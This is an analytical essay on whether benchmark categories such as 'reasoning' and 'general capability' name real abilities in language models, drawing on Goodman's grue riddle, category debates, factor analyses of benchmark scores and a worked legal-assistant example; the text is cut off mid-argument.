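Kendig and Grey concede that once we know a cluster is stable, we can rely on it without mentioning what makes it stable. Martinez (2017), in *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds*, goes further and uses two medical cases to argue that the causes belong in the account of kinds itself. In cancer research, for instance, doctors may need to know which genetic mechanism is at work in a patient before choosing a treatment.

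A realist like Borsboom would also object that a stable pattern of correlations doesn't show what produces the scores. Borsboom and colleagues want validation to focus on how an attribute affects test scores rather than on how it relates to other attributes. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* likewise recommends that psychologists stop treating theories as nomological networks and instead judge them partly by how well they explain things.

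Freiesleben answers that if reasoning causes the scores, it will also produce correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. Even this is slightly too strong, because, as Cronbach and Meehl note, two tests of the same construct can have a low correlation if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

Very different causes can also produce a good fit. Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues, in *Deconstructing the construct*, propose that a psychological attribute may be a system of variables that affect each other, without a common cause. For example, skill at sequences might directly help a model plan. Or the two skills might be unconnected, with scores that rise together across models only because companies train for both.

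To investigate, a company could train one copy of a model only on sequences and then test it on planning and syllogisms. If the training strengthened a common capacity, the copy should improve on both. If skill at sequences helps only with planning, only its planning should improve. If the skills are unconnected, neither should improve. A lack of improvement wouldn't rule out a common capacity, because the copy might have learned only tricks for continuing sequences.

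## Can a merely useful category support inference to new cases?

A company that tests a model's reasoning usually cares about tasks it hasn't tested. It has to make a projection, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Supporters of the utility view think a category can support a projection whenever there is good evidence for that particular projection. Supporters of the discovery view doubt that the evidence will be reliable unless the category names something real, because otherwise there may be no reason for the new cases to resemble the old ones.

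### Green, grue and the next test question

Goodman sets out the basic difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, and we conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman then invents the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But if we conclude that all emeralds are grue, we should expect the first emerald a miner digs up in 2030 to be blue.

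Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Examining more emeralds before 2030 won't help us rule it out, because both hypotheses predict that they will look green. If we start out thinking "green" a million times more likely than "grue", the odds will still be a million to one after another thousand emeralds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that we need to separate "projectible" words, which we can extend to new cases, from the rest.

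*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists the date in the definition of "grue" among several possible faults in the word. Goodman's answer is that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

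Goodman's solution is that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have successfully used it in many past projections. A realist can say instead that emeralds are green because they contain traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb the same light regardless of whether or when anyone examines the stone. This better explains why "green" has worked so well, but it doesn't fully solve the riddle, since we also rely on past experience when we expect chromium to behave the same way in 2030.

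Reynolds describes a version of the riddle for benchmarks. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 legal questions, each with all the necessary text provided. An evaluator could group these successes under "legal reasoning" or under "answering questions of this template", since both names fit every scored item. Then a lawyer asks the model to find the current law, compare several sources and write a memo with citations. An evaluator who chose "legal reasoning" will expect the model to do well, but one who chose the narrower name has no particular reason to. Another thousand questions from the same template would not settle which expectation is right.

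Entrenchment seems to be a poor guide here. People have made successful projections with the word "reasoning" for centuries, but about other people. Hardly anyone has made projections with "answering questions of this template", so Goodman's criterion would apparently favour "reasoning" even when the test supports only the narrow description.

Reynolds doesn't offer a single criterion to replace it. The evaluator has to say which new cases the claim covers, then look for evidence in cases where the rival descriptions predict different results. For example, the evaluator could remove the supplied text from some questions and make the model search for it, or test the model on a sample of the lawyer's actual requests. If the model still succeeds, the result supports describing its ability as "legal reasoning", whereas failure would have counted against that description.

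### Whales, fish and the purpose of a category

The emerald example makes the problem look exotic because nobody is tempted to use "grue". Some writers on rationality have argued about a more ordinary case, whether calling a whale or a dolphin a fish is a mistake.

In *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that a category can be mistaken, and he rejects the defence that a list of fish is only a list and so can't be. He thinks of a category as a guess about which things are similar, and sometimes about which things have a common cause. He imagines someone who defines "electromugnetism" to include lightning, compasses and hypnosis (which Franz Mesmer called "animal magnetism") but to exclude light. Anyone who then asked how electromugnetism works would be looking for one explanation of compasses and hypnosis, and would have left out light, which belongs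 with the compasses.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the other side in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014; recording released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). The Bible says a big fish swallowed Jonah, which some atheists cite as an error. Alexander replies that the ancient Hebrews would not have been wrong to call a whale a fish, even if they had sequenced its genome. He imagines King Solomon with one ministry for water animals and another for land animals. A ministry of mammals would have been impractical because it would have had to manage both whaling boats and cattle.

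In *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, a discussion of the essay, one reader objected that categories should group things that share an explanation, and gave the example of the nine *graha* of Hindu astronomy: the five planets visible to the naked eye, the Sun, the Moon, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. Astronomers had a good reason to group them, since they needed to predict the positions of all nine, and eclipses happen when the Moon is near one of the crossing points. But an astronomer who inferred from the other seven that something shines at those points would have been wrong. Another reader replied that Alexander never claimed that the choice of categories is completely arbitrary, only that different categories suit different purposes.

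Zack Davis argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that our purposes determine which properties we pay attention to, but not which properties occur together. If sailors hear that an unfamiliar animal lives in water, they can predict that it probably has fins and a streamlined body, and they will be right about dolphins, which evolved a similar shape to fish. If they also predict that dolphins lay eggs, because 97% of known fish species do, they will be wrong. The sailors' category is useful and supports some predictions about new animals, but the facts about the animals determine which ones.

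Ancestry is usually a better guide than habitat to whether a newly discovered sea animal lays eggs. Related animals inherit many traits together, whereas life in the water mostly affects the traits that matter for living there. The following views may be right about the word "fish", but the choice of word doesn't change whether the animal lays eggs. According to *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Soares thinks "fish" most naturally covers everything that swims. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis takes up the objection that grouping animals by ancestry is just another arbitrary choice. The philosopher Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, traces the distinction between whales and fish more to changes in culture and language than to scientific discovery.

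A useful category can support the inferences to new cases that its usefulness depends on and mislead us about everything else. For AI evaluation, this suggests that we shouldn't ask whether "reasoning" supports such inferences in general.

### The cost of a boundary drawn for other reasons

Davis uses a numerical example to show that redefining a category can make predictions based on it less accurate. Suppose there are two equally large groups of things with three measurable properties. Members of one group, called Foos, measure about 1, 2 and 3, and members of the other measure about 2, 4 and 6. Someone then redefines "Foo" to cover both groups. If we know only that a thing is a Foo in the new sense, our best guesses for its second and third properties are 3 and 4.5, which are wrong for both groups.

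A Foo with a first measurement of 2 will measure 4 and 6 on the others, as the person who changed the definition may point out. But only someone who still remembers the old groups can predict this, so the new word has made the information harder to pass on.

Davis measures this kind of loss with an example about job titles. Suppose a third of jobs have high pay and an impressive title, and two thirds have low pay and a modest title. Applicants can see only the title, but they can infer the pay from it with certainty. Companies then notice that workers like impressive titles and give half of the low-paid jobs impressive titles too. An impressive title now means high pay only half the time.

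The standard measure of how much one thing tells us about another is mutual information:

I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title)

Here H is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Before the change, all three terms are 0.918 bits, so the title gives 0.918 bits of information about pay. Afterwards, there are three equally common combinations of pay and title, so the last term rises to 1.585 bits. The title now gives 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bits. Although nobody's pay has changed, applicants get nearly three quarters less information about pay from the title.

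A developer who relabels a test of general knowledge as "reasoning" because customers pay more for reasoning makes the label less informative in the same way. The label may be useful for increasing sales, but it isn't useful for predicting what the model will do.

Supporters of the utility view don't have to defend labels like this, because they ask for evidence that supports a stated use. But the example shows that "useful" must be qualified. Davis contrasts a political map that leaves out all mountains with a map of mountains that leaves out Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there. The political map is fine for its purpose. The mountain map also serves a purpose, sparing the mapmaker's feelings, but climbers can't rely on it.

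Davis's standard may be too strict for categories that people use to coordinate. Nothing special happens on the birthday when someone legally becomes an adult, but the law still works, and it would work about as well if a country set the age a year higher or lower. This exception doesn't cover a benchmark score that people use to predict performance.

### Two skills that rise together

A label can accurately describe what a test measures and predict well, yet still fail on new cases. Suppose a test measures how well models solve exam-style mathematics problems, and a company cares about how well they find errors in its accounts. Across today's models, the two skills correlate at 0.8, so the test explains 64% (0.8²) of the variance in finding errors.

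That makes it a good predictor. If a model is two standard deviations above average on the test, the company should expect it to be 1.6 standard deviations above average at finding errors. Such predictions are typically off by √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6 standard deviations.

This correlation could have come about in at least two ways. One ability might underlie both skills, or the skills might be unrelated inside a model and developers with large budgets might train their models hard on both. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes "deep" and "contingent" explanations of such correlations. The equation for a latent variable fits both explanations, since η could be an ability in the models or their developers' effort.

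Now suppose developers start to train models on skill A alone, perhaps because mathematics scores attract attention. If the link existed only because they used to train both skills, the correlation among the new models might fall to 0.1, and the test would explain 1% of the variance. Assume for simplicity that the average and spread of each skill stay the same. Models two standard deviations above average on the test would then average only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean at finding errors. A company still using the old rule would expect 1.6, overestimating these models by 1.4 standard deviations on average.

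If one ability underlies both skills, the link between them should hold up better, since training on mathematics would also improve the model's work on the accounts. The link might still weaken if models learn tricks that work only on exam questions.

I think this is the best case for the discovery view. Two categories can have identical statistics and be equally useful now, yet one can be much safer to rely on in the future because of a fact about the world that the scores don't show.

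However, the link could last without a common ability. One skill might be a component of the other, as arithmetic is of finding errors in accounts. Or customers might always demand both skills, so developers keep training both. A company that buys a model this year can reasonably rely on that practice, just as a driver can rely on cars made in Germany having the lights that German law requires. So a projection needs something that maintains the link in the new cases, but this doesn't have to be a single attribute that the category names, or even something inside the models.

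Correlations between real benchmarks do change. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of scores on four benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once developers introduced models that work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer points out that four benchmarks are too few to confirm that a second dimension exists. Even so, anyone who had treated the earlier pattern as a fixed fact about language models would have been proved wrong within about two years.

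Tests can also correlate with each other as theory predicts and still fail to support inferences to new cases. Reynolds describes a study in which Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But when the researchers ranked the models by their answers and then by their behaviour on related tasks, the rankings didn't match, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. This counts against the hope that a good fit with a nomological network is enough. The network would have to include the behaviour people care about, not just questionnaires.

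### Is it enough to keep checking?

A supporter of the utility view can answer that the company only needs to check that mathematics scores still predict work on the accounts, and doesn't need to know why they do. If the old rule predicts 1.6 for a new model that turns out to be at 0.2, the prediction has missed by more than twice its typical error. After two or three misses like that, the company will drop the rule. It can do so without deciding whether an ability called reasoning exists, a question that Zhao's proposal to establish usefulness first would let it leave for later.

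The discovery side can reply that the company notices the bad predictions too late, when it may already have bought the models and sent out faulty accounts. Someone who understood that the correlation depended on developers' habits would have stopped trusting it as soon as those habits changed.

Companies can check earlier than this reply assumes. Reynolds recommends a "shadow phase", in which people run a system alongside their ordinary work but don't act on its output. Reynolds also rejects using a high-stakes system to learn whether it is safe, since that only shifts the burden of the uncertainty onto whoever gets hurt. In the accounting example, staff could go through the books as usual and compare their results with the model's, and the model's errors would never reach anyone outside the company.

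But a shadow phase measures skill B directly. If the company can run one for every new model, it hardly needs the mathematics test, except perhaps to decide which models to try first. People need projections most when they can't observe the outcome in advance, and checking helps least in those cases. For example, if a model makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 uses, a shadow phase of 500 uses has about a 95% chance of showing no such error.

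An explanation of why good test results should carry over would therefore be very useful for rare or future harms. This supports the discovery view, though less than it may appear to. The company can't tell when a correlation is about to break just by believing that an attribute exists. It would need evidence about what causes the scores and the outcome, and it could collect that evidence on either view. Kane's version of the utility view already requires more support for more ambitious claims. A claim about models that nobody has built yet is very ambitious, so a record of successful predictions isn't enough to support it.

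### Why two sound inferences may not make a third

So far the company has made a single step from a test to an outcome. Most claims about AI products take several steps, and evidence for each step doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Reynolds writes the principle as:

Warr(C<sub>1</sub>) ∧ Warr(C<sub>2</sub>) ⇏ Warr(C<sub>2</sub> ∘ C<sub>1</sub>)

Here "Warr" means that an inference has enough evidence, and C<sub>2</sub> ∘ C<sub>1</sub> is the inference that makes step C<sub>1</sub> and then step C<sub>2</sub>. We can have enough evidence for each step without having enough for the combined inference.

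Reynolds's simplest example concerns a legal assistant. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text. In another, lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a database. These results don't establish that the reviewed memos will be reliable. Suppose the application overlooks a decisive case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations they can see. Then a fifth of the final memos have a serious defect, even though both studies are correct.

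The two studies can't be combined in one inference, although both are about "legal work". To catch this problem, Reynolds asks evaluators to record five things at each end of an inference: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here, one study tests a model and counts correct answers, while the other tests an application with lawyers and counts invented citations. Multiplying 90% by 99% therefore wouldn't give the success rate of anything.

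Sometimes all five things match and the combined inference still fails. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one after review. Then:

P(Z | B) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(Z | D = d, B) P(D = d | B)

In words, we take each possible state of the draft, multiply its probability at a given benchmark score by the probability that the final memo is defective in that case, and add up the results. But a typical study of review estimates P(Z | D), which averages over all the systems, rather than P(Z | D, B). The substitution is safe if the benchmark score gives no further information about the final memo once we know the state of the draft.

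Suppose 40 of 100 drafts from a low-scoring system contain a defect, always a fake citation, and reviewers catch every one. A high-scoring system has defects in 10 of 100 drafts, but these are mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch 5. Reviewers have then caught 45 of 50 defects, or 90%. If we apply that rate to both systems, we expect 4 defective memos from the low-scoring system after review and 1 from the high-scoring one. The actual numbers are 0 and 5, so a company relying on the combined rate would choose the wrong system.

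Some legal publishers have made claims of this kind about tools that look up documents in a trusted database before answering. One advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". As Reynolds reports, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that the publishers offered no empirical evidence for such claims. When they tested the tools, products from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The publishers had inferred that the answers would be good because the database was good, without checking that one led to the other.

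Reynolds also works through an imaginary law firm in Ontario that wants to use an assistant for two kinds of employment-law question. The firm will accept the assistant for a given use only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the memos have a serious defect after a lawyer's review, and if no citation in a final memo leads nowhere. It tests 200 requests of each kind, once with ordinary search results and once with irrelevant cases added:

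| Request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the true rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Below 2.35% | Acceptable |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Below 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Above 5.90% | Unacceptable |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Above 8.41% | Unacceptable |

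The firm's overall defect rate for "employment law" under ordinary conditions would have been 19 of 400 memos, or 4.75%. Neither kind of request has a defect rate close to that. The firm would have rejected the assistant for work it does well. With a higher limit, it would have accepted the assistant for work it does badly.

The firm's results support using the assistant for questions about termination clauses, at least until someone updates the model or the database. They don't confirm that the developer's legal-reasoning benchmark predicts anything, because the firm tested only one system and so couldn't check whether systems with different benchmark scores also differed in defects. The firm has stopped relying on the benchmark and started again from evidence closer to its own work, which Reynolds calls replacement.

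This approach doesn't require legal reasoning to be a real attribute, which suits the utility view. The discovery view could offer the firm only limited help. Even if researchers proved that the model has a general capacity for legal reasoning and that this capacity causes its benchmark scores, the firm would still need to know how the search tool and the lawyers perform. For example, the search tool might not retrieve the decisive case, however well the model reasons about the cases it receives.

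## Do capability categories name distinct abilities?

Companies report separate scores for reasoning, coding and mathematics, which suggests that these are separate abilities. If they are, two coding benchmarks should agree about which models are better more closely than a coding benchmark agrees with a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found only a small difference. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the two figures, apparently by mistake.)

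Some of this agreement is easy to explain. A few benchmarks include models from as far back as 2019, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Epoch also included pairs of benchmarks that had only five models in common. But correlations this high are hard to reconcile with what *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the "naive assumption" behind many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability.

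### Counting the factors

Factor analysis estimates how many latent variables are needed to account for all the correlations together. Principal component analysis, a close relative, finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variance as possible, including variance that only one test has.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Each benchmark's scores are standardized to a variance of 1, for a total of 5. The first component has a variance of 4.50, or 90% of the total, and the second has 0.35. To see how much could be due to chance, Krakauer used a check called parallel analysis, shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. In 95% of the shuffled data sets, the first component stayed below 2.06 and the second below 1.48. In the real data, the first component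 is far above its threshold and the second is far below.

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, though the fit was poor by the usual standards. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac looked in 591 models for the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, but couldn't get those abilities to fit. They found a general factor that affected every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor that combined reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

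Most of the newer studies also find one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also keeps only one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three pass parallel analysis. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) instead chooses the number of dimensions that best predicts held-out scores. For 84 models and 133 benchmarks, that number was two, with one dimension for overall capability and another that separates benchmarks by subject.

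Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, though they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They used a looser rule, which keeps any factor with a variance above 1. This rule can keep too many factors when there are few models. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49, so the rule would keep it, but 65% of the shuffled data sets had a second component with a higher variance.

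The factors found also depend on which models and benchmarks are included. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results mainly to changes in the models over time and overly narrow sets of benchmarks. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) adds that an ability can't show up as a dimension if no benchmark tests it or if the models hardly differ in it. For example, current models can all write grammatical English, so a factor analysis of their scores won't find a grammar factor, even though a model without grammar would fail nearly every test. The number of factors therefore isn't a count of the abilities models have.

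### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. The first component captures about half the variance and gives the benchmarks similar positive weights. The second, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

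The article offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each requires separate work, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks after learning only to predict text.

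Claude's profile is a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its 2024 and 2025 models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The article suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy data for each industry if any good training improved everything. Still, a developer might buy such data even if skills transfer fairly well, because training directly on it could be cheaper than relying on transfer.

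### General factors without a general ability

Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not a general ability underlies them, a problem psychologists have long faced with human intelligence. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a random sample of them, so two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

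Suppose language models have 1,000 small skills that vary independently from model to model, and a test score is the sum of the skills the test draws on. Test 1 draws on 810 of them, test 2 on 640 and test 3 on 490. If the samples are random, we should expect tests 1 and 2 to share 81% of 640 skills, or about 518. If all the skills vary equally, the correlation between the two tests is:

r<sub>12</sub> = 518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72

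The same calculation gives 0.63 for tests 1 and 3 and 0.56 for tests 2 and 3. These are exactly the correlations that a single latent variable produces when its loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Adding more tests wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. If two tests draw on shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of the skills, their expected correlation is √p<sub>1</sub> × √p<sub>2</sub>, which has the same form as the product of two loadings, λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub>. In this example, a high general score means only that a model is good at many small things.

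In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a textbook, for instance. Once growth has levelled off, the level of each ability is:

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

Here K<sub>i</sub> is the level that ability *i* would reach on its own, and M<sub>ij</sub> is how much each point of ability *j* adds to it. If two abilities have uncorrelated K values with equal variance, and each point of either ability adds 0.425 points to the other, the abilities will correlate at 2 × 0.425 / (1 + 0.425²), which is again 0.72.

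As Krakauer puts it, the general factor in theories like these is a statistical regularity but not a cause. Both theories could apply to language models. A benchmark question may draw on many fragments of knowledge and technique that a model learned from different parts of its training data, and learning to write code may make mathematics easier to learn. In the contingent world, the common cause is the developer's budget. So a large general factor is compatible with a model having one ability or thousands, and with a developer having enough money to train for all of them.

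### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so the general factor might just reflect size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined this using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

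The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but not most of it.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model that includes size explicitly. In simplified notation, it has two steps:

f = w log n + u

x = Lf + e

In the first equation, a language model's capabilities *f* depend on its number of parameters *n* and on other influences *u*. In the second, its test scores *x* depend on those capabilities and on test-specific error *e*. Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, because small models can get some answers right by chance and large ones can't score above 100%.

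An ordinary factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share. The structured model split that factor into three main ones, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and mostly a proxy for size. But when Kearns used the S-shaped curve without any information about size, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the factor, with size making little difference.

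The structured model was somewhat better at prediction. Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The improvement over principal components isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Both sets of capability estimates predicted the missing scores far better than size did, so they must contain much information that isn't about size.

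I also doubt that we should control for model size when testing whether a general ability exists. If larger models do better because they have more of that ability, controlling for size removes part of the ability we are trying to detect. Similarly, controlling for hours of practice would hide real differences in skill between pianists, because practice is one of the things that produces skill.

### Changes over time

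Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make scores correlate across benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, so the general factor isn't only a by-product of comparing old models with new ones.

The factor may be getting weaker, though. On the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer thinks the models' abilities really did diverge, as developers stopped all relying on larger models and more data and began to specialise. That is plausible, but the two samples are so small that the drop could be due to chance. A still lower figure of 64%, for models that reason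 at length, comes from only four models.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain one capability at the expense of another. I think the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern, which would appear even if no model traded one skill for another. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, and if the remainders on the five benchmarks vary equally, their average correlation must be about −0.25. Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

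### Is there a separate reasoning ability?

If "reasoning" names a distinct ability, tests with that label should group together from one study to the next, but often they don't. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor included both mathematics tests and BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In Maimon and colleagues' results, the science questions in GPQA belong to a factor for graduate-level reasoning, while a mathematics test belongs to a different factor with a test of judging summaries, perhaps because both require exactness. One of Kearns's factors combines logical deduction with detecting sarcasm. Tracking objects as people swap them also takes several steps, but it belongs mainly to another factor.

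In Krakauer's data, competition mathematics and GPQA scores still correlate after the first component is removed. Some pairs must correlate less negatively than others, so it matters which pairs do, and a link between two hard reasoning tests makes sense. But the correlation between these two fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second. A definition of reasoning based on that link would have needed revision within months.

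Factors can also reflect the tests more than the models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions from six benchmarks, with the number of factors set at three. The questions tend to group by the benchmark they came from. Each benchmark may measure its own mix of abilities, or models may differ in how well they handle each benchmark's format.

Some skills seem to be separate from the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a test that involves choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both. A separate ability for abstract reasoning would explain this,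 but so would trouble interpreting images, since the models generally did better when the researchers presented the tests as text.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) makes a similar case for creativity. Across 83 models, one factor explains 81.5% of the variance in six areas of creative work, and it still explains 76.8% after the researchers remove what a measure of fluid reasoning can predict. They conclude that creativity isn't just reasoning. But thousands of small skills could also produce this result, because removing one measure of reasoning doesn't remove everything else that good models have in common.

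### A scale for general capability

People who want to know how fast AI is improving need a measure as well as a factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calls a composite of 41 benchmarks, puts every model on one scale. It relies on the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models close to that difficulty. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88% and a model one unit below should score 27%. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. It can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link the benchmarks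 they were run on.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Lewis objects that the size of the gaps between models comes from the assumed curve. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the logistic curve, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on this choice. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We can replace every C with e<sup>C</sup> and every D with e<sup>D</sup>, and rewrite the curve so that it predicts the same scores. The models' capabilities are now about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Progress is steady on the first scale and speeds up on the second, even though the models' answers and their order haven't changed.

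Lewis considers the choice among ordinary curves a relatively minor problem because it would not change the broad picture of progress. He worries more about the choice of benchmarks. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and a benchmark that separates similar models more sharply will show a larger rise in scores for the same real improvement. The α in the equation is supposed to correct for this, but it can do so only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

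Epoch's index shows faster progress from about the middle of 2024. Around then, developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, on average. Part of the acceleration might therefore come from testing models on the things they had just become good at. Lewis calls this analysis far from conclusive, because the index may have corrected for the change properly.

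A poor scale doesn't show that the attribute is unreal. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers differed in the size of a degree because the two liquids don't expand in quite the same way as they warm, but both still measured temperature.

### Judging the two categories

General capability has stronger statistical support, but that isn't enough for the discovery view. If Thomson is right, the small skills produce the scores and "general capability" is just a name for having many of them. Borsboom might not ask whether Epoch's index is valid, because Epoch describes it as a composite, like the Apgar score.

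Supporters of the utility view can accept all this and keep using the index. Good evidence supports using it to rank models roughly and to estimate how a model would do on a similar benchmark. The evidence for using it to say that progress has doubled in speed is much weaker. *One Capability or Many?* reports that tests of factor structure and tests of prediction disagree about benchmarks meant to reflect economic value, so finding a single factor doesn't guarantee that the scores predict what a buyer cares about.

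On the utility view, the value of the label "reasoning" depends on whether it helps to predict anything that the general score doesn't. Epoch's medians of 0.79 and 0.68 suggest that it helps a little. A company that has only coding scores usually won't make a bad choice if it uses them to pick a model for reasoning tasks.

Reasoning is less well supported as a category on Cronbach and Meehl's view, because reasoning tests correlate almost as strongly with tests of other things as they do with each other. Ilić and Gignac could not fit the human abilities to language models' scores, which also counts against borrowing the human network unchanged. Slater would look for a cluster that stays together as models change, but the link between competition mathematics and GPQA apparently did not last.

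Kendell and Jablensky would call "models that reason" a valid category only if there were a gap between those models and others. Developers' switch to models that work through problems at length might have produced one, but Krakauer includes only four models from that period, and none of the factor studies looked for a gap. The category can still be useful to someone who needs to know which models will take longer and cost more to run.

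### Training one skill and testing the rest

Collecting more correlations won't show which explanation is right, because the explanations can predict the same correlations. Epoch's article suggests testing whether an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for correlates with the general dimension. But it notes that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks count as unusual.

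A developer could learn more by training a copy of a model on one skill and testing it on others, as in the example of sequences, planning and syllogisms. The amount of improvement matters, because several explanations predict some. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, as in the examples above, and the training raises the copy's score on test 1 by one standard deviation. The expected gain on test 2, also in standard deviations, depends on why the tests correlate:

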